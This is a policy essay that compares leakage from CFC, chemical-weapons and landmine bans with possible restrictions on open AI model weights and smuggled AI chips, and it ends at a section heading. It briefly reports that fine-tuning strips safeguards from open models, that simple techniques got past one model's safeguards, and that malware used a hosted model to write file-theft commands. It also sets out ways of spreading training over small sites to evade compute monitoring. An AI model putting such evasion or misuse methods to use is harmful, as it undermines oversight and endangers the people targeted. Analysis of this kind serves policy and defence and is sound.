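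Emissions allow a closer comparison between the smuggling and the CFC-11 violation. AFEAS, an industry project that compiled production figures, calculated that 166 Gg of CFC-12 made by its reporting companies escaped in 1996. If all the smuggled gas was CFC-12 and soon leaked out, it added 12 to 24 per cent to those emissions. The CFC-11 violation added 23 per cent to CFC-11 emissions, so the two episodes were probably of similar relative size, though the evidence for CFC-11 is far better.

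### Chemical weapons and landmines

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of them. Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were equivalent to less than 2 per cent of that total. A leakage rate can't be calculated, because nobody has published a total weight for the hidden weapons that searchers later found in Syria. Even that weight wouldn't set an upper limit on what the old government kept, since most of the problems with Syria's original declaration are unresolved. The evidence shows only that at least two of the eight states that declared chemical weapons, Syria and Libya, hid some. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared mustard agent and chemical artillery shells that his government had concealed, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

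Tonnage would be a poor guide to Syria's attacks anyway, because most of them used chlorine, which was never part of the declared stock.

Ninety-four members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed over 55 million mines, which is a fairly solid baseline. The number of new mines is unknown, so again the leakage rate can't be calculated. Permitted stocks are small compared with the number destroyed. Landmine Monitor reports that 62 members kept mines for training and research. Bangladesh and Finland held more than 12,000 each, and another 21 members held more than 1,000 each. Together, those 23 countries held at least 45,000, about 0.1 per cent of the number destroyed.

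Counting countries is the best available substitute for counting mines. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new mine use by five governments. Four were among the 35 countries outside the treaty (11 per cent) and one, Ukraine, was among its 162 members (0.6 per cent). Armed groups laid mines in 12 more countries, as well as in Myanmar. Counting countries gives the same weight to a few mines on a smuggling path in Iran as to the vast Russian minefields in Ukraine.

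Counting the countries with mined land would overstate current use. MAG reports that at least 65 countries and territories have known or suspected antipersonnel mines, roughly four times as many as have confirmed new use. In most of those 65, the mines are left over from old wars.

### The figures compared

| Leakage | Baseline | Rate | Detection lag | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra CFC-11, 13 Gg a year | Emissions in 2008–2012, 56 Gg a year | 23 per cent | 5 years | Good for the total, fair for the source |
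| Extra CFC-11, 13 Gg a year | Peak emissions, about 350 Gg a year | 3.7 per cent | 5 years | Good |
| Extra CFC-11, 120–440 Gg in all | Expected date of ozone recovery | 0.4–1.3 years' delay | 5 years | Fair; depends on leaks from old foam |
| CFCs smuggled into the US, 20 million pounds in 1996 | US production in 1986, about 357,000 tons | 2.5–3 per cent | Unclear; officials knew before the ban | Poor |
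| CFC-12 smuggled into the US, 3.75–7.5 million pounds a year in 1996–97 | US demand in the late 1990s, 27 million pounds a year | 14–28 per cent | Unclear; officials knew before the ban | Poor |
| Syria's hidden chemical weapons | Declared stocks worldwide, 72,000 tonnes | None possible | 12 years; inspectors had suspicions within one | Good that they existed, poor on the amount |
| Syrian government's chemical attacks, 217 to about 330 | No usable baseline | None possible | Hours to report, up to 9 years to attribute | Good on who, fair on how many |
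| Chemical incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, 292 | All terrorist incidents, 1970–2015 | 0.19 per cent | Varies | Fair; mostly before the convention |
| New antipersonnel mines | Mines destroyed, over 55 million | None possible | Varies | Poor on amounts |
| Governments laying mines | 162 treaty members and 35 other countries | 0.6 per cent of members, 11 per cent of others | Varies | Good for Russia and Myanmar, weaker for Iran |

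### Leakage nobody detected

Every rate in the table depends on what was detected, and the rates are least reliable where the evidence comes from catching people. The Minnesota Daily reported in 1997 that American officials admitted their crackdown was stopping only a fraction of the smuggled CFCs, so a count based on seizures alone would have missed most of the trade.

Air measurements pick up CFC-11 from any source, legal or not, but they can't detect gas still inside foam, and they reveal a slow leak much less readily than a sudden one. The World Meteorological Organization concluded in 2022 that gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about old products made it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

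For chemical weapons, the bias could be severe. In both Libya and Syria, the hidden weapons came to light only after the government fell and its successor cooperated with inspectors. Most governments that said they had declared all their stocks have never been checked in this way, so the two proven cases of hidden stockpiles are a minimum.

Differences in monitoring also distort comparisons between treaties. The Montreal Protocol's leakage is easy to see because scientists have measured the atmosphere for decades. A badly monitored ban can appear to have less leakage than a well-monitored one. Estimates can be too high as well, particularly when they come from campaigners who want stricter enforcement or from companies losing sales to smugglers.

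### The world without the treaties

Leakage rates also leave out what would have happened without a ban. Newman, Oman and colleagues simulated this in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), assuming that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67 per cent by 2065. The CFC-11 violation will deplete ozone by less than 0.1 per cent at its worst, so the loss avoided by 2020 was at least 170 times as large.

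The result depends on the assumed growth rate. The World Meteorological Organization calls a similar scenario, with growth of 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, "extreme". The rate is hard to choose because past growth in CFC-11 emissions depends on the starting year. Emissions reached about 350 Gg in 1974 and fell below 300 Gg by 1979–1982, after the United States and several European countries restricted CFCs in spray cans. By 1987 they were back at 350 Gg. Emissions therefore grew by about 3 per cent a year after 1982, but showed no net growth from 1974 to 1987.

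A more cautious comparison assumes that emissions would have stayed at their peak. By 2008–2012, actual emissions were 294 Gg a year below that peak, and the violation then undid about 4 per cent of the reduction. National restrictions might have achieved some of the cut without a treaty, but the rebound in the 1980s suggests they wouldn't have been enough.

Nobody has a similar model for the weapons treaties. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and only four now appear to be making or developing them. Some of that decline would have happened without the mine treaty. The United States, for example, stopped exporting mines five years before the treaty opened for signature. Use among members is also low partly because governments that expected to need mines had good reason not to join.

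### What made the difference

There are too few cases to separate the causes statistically, but comparisons within each treaty help.

**The number of producers** affected how quickly legal production ended. A UNEP document lists 20 companies or groups that reported their production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for 1981, one of which had already stopped producing them. Governments could negotiate with so few firms, and some of them stood to gain from a ban. Welch notes that the companies that had developed CFCs largely developed the replacements too, and that DuPont had patented several ways of making HFCs by 1988.

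Although there were few established producers, an unknown number of hidden factories made CFC-11 illegally. The leakage depended on how many other people could start production.

**Ease of manufacture** varies widely between the banned products. Mines can be made in a small workshop, and Landmine Monitor lists armed groups in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen that have made them in recent years. Making CFC-11 takes a chemical plant, though possibly a small one. Sarin is much harder to make, and only one armed group has killed people with it. These differences fit the pattern of leakage fairly well, except that chlorine needs no manufacture and armed groups still rarely use it.

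**Substitutes** help explain that exception. Armed groups had bombs, and later drones, that served them as well with less trouble. CFC-12 had a good substitute, but converting an old car's air conditioner to use it cost more than topping it up with CFC-12, so smugglers had customers until the cars wore out. The return of CFC-11 may have had a similar cause, if its legal replacement was in fact getting harder to buy. A substitute doesn't have to be perfect to reduce leakage, but the last users have to be able to afford it.

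**Visibility** limited leakage less than one might expect. CFC-11 is unusually easy to trace to human activity. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, air trapped in polar snow before industrial production began contains no measurable amount of it, so a rise can't come from volcanoes or other natural sources. The violation still took five years to come to light, and production may have begun falling before then. In Syria, people reported chlorine attacks within hours, but the attacks continued for years.

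Formal inspections do not predict leakage any better. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements by type of oversight, and nearly 40 per cent had none. It places the Chemical Weapons Convention in the top category, where an independent body can check what governments report. Yet a member of that convention committed the most flagrant violation by any member of the three treaties. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, though air measurements partly make up for that.

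**The stakes for the violator** explain why exposure worked in China and failed in Syria. China's government had little to lose by closing small chemical plants whose owners were breaking Chinese law. Assad was fighting to stay in power and used chlorine to terrorise towns he couldn't capture. Ukraine is fighting an invasion, and the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty fear one. Criticism from other countries matters little to governments in that position.

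Leakage seems to be worst when a violator has a lot at stake and the banned thing is both useful and easy to get. High stakes alone are not always enough, since even armed groups facing destruction seldom used chemical weapons, probably because they had better weapons.

### Paying for compliance

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the three agreements with a large fund to help members stop making and using the banned product. Its members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which can pay for things like new equipment in a refrigerator factory. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending. China and India joined the protocol only after members agreed to create the fund, which is good evidence that payment widened the membership.

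The funding's effect on cheating is harder to judge. It helped China close its declared CFC plants early, but illegal production of CFC-11 followed a few years later. Paying a known factory to close doesn't stop someone else from opening a hidden one, and may help the newcomer by removing a competitor. Welch argues that rich countries gave developing ones too little support to end CFC production and punished violations too lightly.

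International donors gave $761 million to mine action in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor, more than the Multilateral Fund's new budget, which averages about $232 million a year. Three-quarters of the donors' money went to programmes that clear mines, and none of it was a reward for not laying them. Ukraine received the most, $252 million, in a year when its army was probably laying mines. Withholding the money would mainly hurt civilians, so donors can't easily use it to enforce the treaty.

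### Unable or unwilling?

Political scientists disagree about why governments break treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally try to keep their promises, because they join treaties that suit their interests and their officials then find it easier to follow the rules than to keep reconsidering them. On this view, most violations happen because the rules are ambiguous, the government lacks the money or administrative capacity to carry them out, or the required changes take time. The remedy is usually clearer rules and practical help, with punishment playing a minor part.

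George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean a treaty requires little. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. Governments usually have more to gain from cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold. If governments mostly sign shallow agreements, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary, but that doesn't show that deep agreements can hold without it.

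Several cases fit the first explanation. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its mines and only began sending them to Croatia for destruction in 2024, and the process stopped again the next year. Nobody accuses Greece of wanting to use the mines. Of the 32 members that still have mined land to clear by a deadline, 26 have been working on it for 20 years or more. Colombia can't stop rebels from laying mines in places its police don't control. The rule that factories must destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" is so ambiguous that governments can disagree about what counts as a violation.

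Russia's CFC production only partly fits Chayes and Chayes's account. As they would predict, the government missed the 1996 deadline during an economic collapse, and the factories closed once foreign donors funded the closures. But Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports that half of the factories' capacity of 52,700 tonnes a year was for export, and that owners and local gangsters were sharing the profits. The state may have been unable to comply, but the people selling the gas didn't want to. The same distinction probably applies to CFC-11 in China, where factory owners broke the law deliberately and local officials may have lacked the means, or the will, to stop them.

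Syria fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Its government understood the rules and had international help to destroy its weapons, but hid some of them anyway. The convention required it to give up, during a war, weapons it valued, and the punishments were too weak or too rare to deter it.

The Mine Ban Treaty also supports them, though less directly. It attracted many countries that had little use for mines, while most of the heaviest users stayed out. When the threat from Russia gave members more reason to want mines, five left. Until then, the treaty had required little of Finland and Poland that they wouldn't have done anyway, but the threat suddenly made it a real constraint on them.

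The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case for either side to claim as evidence. It was a deep agreement, since it required countries to give up a product they were using at a rate of about a million tonnes a year, and compliance was high. It cut non-members off from trade in CFCs, a substantial punishment of the kind Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect a deep agreement to need. It also offered money and extra time, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. And as substitutes became cheaper, compliance required less sacrifice each year. Because all of this happened together, the protocol's success can't show how well a deep ban would work without a good substitute.

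## What would leak from a restriction on AI models that are already public?

A government could order websites to take down a published AI model and could bar companies from selling access to it, but it couldn't recover the copies people had already made. It also couldn't stop developers in other countries from publishing new models, and in December 2026 the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed one. The chips that run AI models are easier to restrict because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, but smugglers probably supplied between a fifth and a half of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

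### What could be restricted

Governments could intervene at five points, and something different would leak at each.

| What is restricted | What would leak | A possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Public hosting of the model's files | Copies that people can still download elsewhere | Monthly downloads before the ban |
| Commercial services that run the model | Users who switch to foreign or unlicensed services | Users before the ban |
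| Possession of the files | Private copies that their owners keep | None, because nobody knows how many copies exist |
| New releases | Capability, when a developer outside the agreement publishes a better model | The best closed model, measured in months behind |
| The chips that models run on | Computing power | A country's total computing power, or the world's |

American officials have considered restricting hosting and commercial services. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a proposal to let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped it because they feared it would stifle innovation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House later debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the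 Chinese developers, but backed off for now.

None of these measures would delete a file from someone's computer. Tom's Hardware noted that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible. Existing bans are much narrower. The US defence department bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and some other agencies block it internally, according to a document that Senator Cotton's office published.

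### Copies don't run out

A 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12 could top up about ten cars before it was empty. An AI model is a file, so its owner can use it or give copies away and still have it. If the number of copies doubled every month, a single surviving copy would become more than a thousand in ten months. Deleting 99.9 per cent of the copies might therefore achieve very little, whereas seizing the same share of smuggled CFC-12 would have ended the trade.

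The files are large but easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on one portable drive.

Running a model takes time on a chip, which is scarce. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them just to hold Kimi K3 in that format. A company or a criminal group with money could buy or rent that many, but most individuals couldn't. Restricting chips could therefore limit how many people use the largest public models at once, though it wouldn't limit how many have a copy.

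That limit weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less.

### Models that were withdrawn

The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. A few months later the company published the next version openly.

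Developers have also withdrawn models that they had released on purpose. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and soon took it down, saying they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded it put it back online. That August the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but other users hosted copies there.

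Nobody can say how many copies of these models still exist. A website can count downloads from its own pages, but not the copies that people pass on or delete. Withdrawing a model is ineffective if even one copy remains public.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mythos later came back on a limited basis. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model this way. Users can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data).

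### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the resulting smuggling is the best-measured illicit trade in AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

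Epoch AI reached this figure by first adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

A rough version of the calculation depends heavily on a few numbers. Two cases make up about 90 per cent of the reported chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, although they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half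 of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. If the authorities and the press notice a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000.

The 25 per cent detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but an upper limit of only 60 per cent in a footnote. Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 per cent would multiply the total by eight.

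The second method starts from the sellers in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It assumed that dealers handled about 82 per cent of the trade and that end users arranged the rest themselves. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final estimate combines the results of both methods.

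Other estimates are lower, but within the same range. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. In one calculation, CNAS (2025) estimated a stock of around 100,000 H100s from 132 online listings for restricted chips, but it called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

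Trade statistics are a better check because they don't depend on catching anyone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

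As with CFC-11, the leakage looks small or large depending on the baseline. The central estimate for smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. On that basis, smuggled chips made up from a fifth to more than half of the Chinese total.

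The chip smugglers' methods resemble those that Miami customs officers saw in the 1990s. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia on false documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. It also describes the arrest of three people accused of falsely certifying that 750 servers, worth about $170 million, weren't going to China.

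More cases have followed. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an arrest in another large case on 1 October. Most of these allegations have not yet been proved in court.

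Counting only documented shipments would miss nearly all of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched public records and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, plus 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes. The shipments are worth less than half of one per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

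### New models from elsewhere

Foreign developers could supply AI models to people in a country that restricts them, as Chinese and Indian factories supplied CFCs in the 1990s. Smugglers had to carry the CFCs across borders, but anyone with an internet connection can download a model's weights once a developer publishes them.

How much capability would leak depends on how good those foreign models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

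Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day, even without new releases. Other major open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind at launch. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap with the laboratories' best internal models is probably longer.

Other researchers find somewhat longer gaps, especially in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute.

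| Estimate | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General performance, best model | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General performance, average since January | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI had measured a cybersecurity gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up. They may still trail by more on a particular task than on a general index. For example, they are about seven months behind on Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, which measures visual and spatial reasoning.

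In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's AI testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

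Raschka's two leading models give a rough idea of what a ban on releases by a single country could achieve. If a perfectly enforced ban had stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, the best downloadable model on 3 December would have been Ergo, and downloaders would have been 177 days behind instead of 93, a difference of only about 12 weeks. Ergo had been out for just two days, so the effect would have been larger in November.

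Chips have far fewer alternative suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### What the rules leave out

AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 technologies and would restrict the deployment of some models abroad. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, as the Montreal Protocol left old refrigerators alone. It also doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

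On that reading, foreigners could keep using the Chinese models that are already online. Unlike the refrigerators covered by the Montreal Protocol's exception, model files don't wear out. The draft would put new open-source exports through a simplified licensing process, which could reduce future leakage if officials refused licences for the most capable models, but could change nothing if they approved every application.

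The White House's AI framework also takes a hands-off approach to open models and relies on voluntary cooperation with developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A lobbyist told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

The chip controls also have a large exemption. Chinese companies may generally rent restricted chips in other countries, subject to some conditions on who uses them and for what. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals because the chips stay outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build models in data centres there and take them home (cited in Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. If the engineers succeeded, China benefited from the computing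 power without importing the chips.

### Users who never agreed

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that licences are hard to enforce once the weights are public.

Some hostile use is well documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. It sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, which wrote commands for searching and copying files from the victim's computer. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence hacking group. The malware used a copy of Qwen hosted on Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut off its access, but not if the attackers had run the model on their own server.

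Criminals do run models privately. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported the same month that offenders were fine-tuning freely available video models on abuse material. The charity finds the videos that offenders share, so it can't tell how many people do this.

There is much less public evidence about armed groups. This may be because few of them have found downloaded models useful, or because nobody can see when they use them. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for suspicious users and report what it finds, but no company has records of what a group does with a model on its own machine.

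The evidence on hacking is also hard to interpret, because tests show what a criminal could do with a model but not whether any has done it. In tests that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, Lambert still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it. Disclosures alone are weak evidence of criminal use, since defenders use the same models to find flaws and repair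 them. Finding a flaw is also only the first step. To use the Firefox attack, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

### What could anyone detect?

A running model emits nothing that a monitoring station like Gosan, which helped trace the CFC-11, could detect. But several things around a model are visible, and some are easier to monitor than a hidden chemical plant.

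Public hosting would be the easiest leak to detect because anyone can search Hugging Face, which had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. Inspectors could search for a banned model by name or exact file contents. A user could defeat a search for identical files by changing the weights slightly, so inspectors would also have to test how suspicious models behave. New releases are just as visible, because developers want people to know about them. Inspectors could detect an openly published model almost immediately, whereas illicit CFC-11 production took five years to detect.

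*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory rather than looking for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

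Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognise a training run from a data centre's power use if the owner were trying to hide the run. They also warn that a violator could spread the work over many small sites.

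A violator might not need many chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial limit on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 5,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the limit in about 29 days. Those 5,000 chips have less than one per cent of the computing power smuggled into China, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

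The best models now take much more computing power than that to train, so a higher limit would be easier to police. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to lower the limit over time, which would mean monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips. Inspectors looking for CFC-11 factories didn't have this problem, because the amount of raw material needed to make a tonne of the gas stayed the same.

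One of the more promising controls on training would not restrict the use of models that are already public. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, for example by letting 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could not take part efficiently in a large training run, but its owner could still use it to run almost any downloaded model, because users' questions and the model's answers are text, which takes up very little data.

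Private use is the hardest to detect. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring every running copy of a model by keeping its weights inside a secure data centre and watching that building closely. Nobody can do that with weights already on thousands of private drives. Investigators would have to rely on informants, seized computers and whatever users chose to publish, much as researchers do when they try to count home-made landmines.

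## How much leakage could a restriction on AI models tolerate?

The amount of leakage a restriction could tolerate depends on how harm grows with leakage. If each misuse does a little damage, as with fraud, a restriction that lets a fifth of it through still prevents most of the harm. If a single success would be a catastrophe, whether even a one per cent leak is tolerable depends on how likely each person who gets through is to succeed. Some of the disagreement over open-weight models comes from people having different harms in mind.

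### Proportional harm and single catastrophes

Ozone loss is roughly proportional to the total amount of gas that escapes, so one per cent of the emissions does about one per cent of the harm. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whether it was smuggled or sold legally.

Attacks with a dangerous AI model may not work like that. Suppose n people try to cause a catastrophe with one, each succeeds with probability q, and nobody's attempt affects anyone else's. Each person fails with probability 1 − q, so all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

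1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a ban cuts the number of would-be attackers from 1,000 to 10, a leakage rate of 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Each attacker's chance of success (q) | Risk with 1,000 attackers | Risk with 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 | Almost 100 per cent | 65 per cent |

At the same leakage rate, the ban removes nearly all the risk in the first case but only about a third of it in the second. The difference comes from the expected number of successes, n × q. When that number is well below one, risk is roughly proportional to leakage, as it is for ozone. But if q is 0.1, 1,000 attackers would succeed about 100 times, and stopping 99 per cent of them would still leave one expected success. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent would require stopping every attacker, since even one would have a 10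 per cent chance of succeeding.

The formula gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, not the expected number. If each catastrophe killed 10,000 people, cutting the expected number from 100 to one would save 990,000 lives on average, so the ban could hardly be called a failure even though a 65 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe remained. That chance would be the main concern only if the first catastrophe would be about as bad as a hundred, for example because it ended civilisation.

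### Who gets through, and when

A ban probably stops casual users first. People with skill, money and patience are more likely to find a copy of a banned model and to succeed with it.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attackers are novices with a 0.05 per cent chance of success each, and the other ten are experts with a 5 per cent chance each. The average chance is still about 0.1 per cent, and the risk without a ban about 64 per cent. But if the ban stops all the novices and none of the experts, the risk falls only to 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when everyone was equally capable. Attackers may also learn from each other, in which case one success makes the next more likely.

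Better defences lower the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates defences that make an attempt less likely to succeed from those that reduce the harm if it does. Suppose a ban holds the number of attackers at ten for a period, with q at 0.001, and defenders use that time to cut q to 0.0001. If all 1,000 attackers then get the model, the total risk over both periods is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without the ban. If the defenders do nothing, the ban only delays the 63 per cent risk.

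### Fraud, mass killing and superintelligence

Fraud is the easiest case. Smugglers may have supplied 14 to 28 per cent of American demand for CFC-12 in the late 1990s, and a ban on AI models that leaked as much could still prevent most AI-assisted fraud. The main complication is that a few criminals may do most of the harm. If the tenth of fraudsters who evade a ban commit half of the fraud, stopping the rest prevents only half of the losses. Many of those stopped would also switch to different tools.

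For mass-casualty attacks, the main question is whether q is nearer 0.001 or 0.1. History suggests a low number, since even Aum Shinrikyo's scientists killed only thirteen people on the Tokyo subway. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal" technology, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that a biological attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. But Aum had no AI model to correct its mistakes, so its record is a poor guide to what a similar group could do now. Tests of models can't establish q either, because they measure how well a model answers questions about an attack, not how often people would carry one out.

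A state or company that builds a dangerous AI system is a different problem, because there are only a few candidates and each might have a good chance of succeeding. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that this cannot be allowed to happen "even once". (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.) They add that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share of the total. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If they could all work together efficiently, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training a model, in about half an hour.

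### The case that restriction is futile

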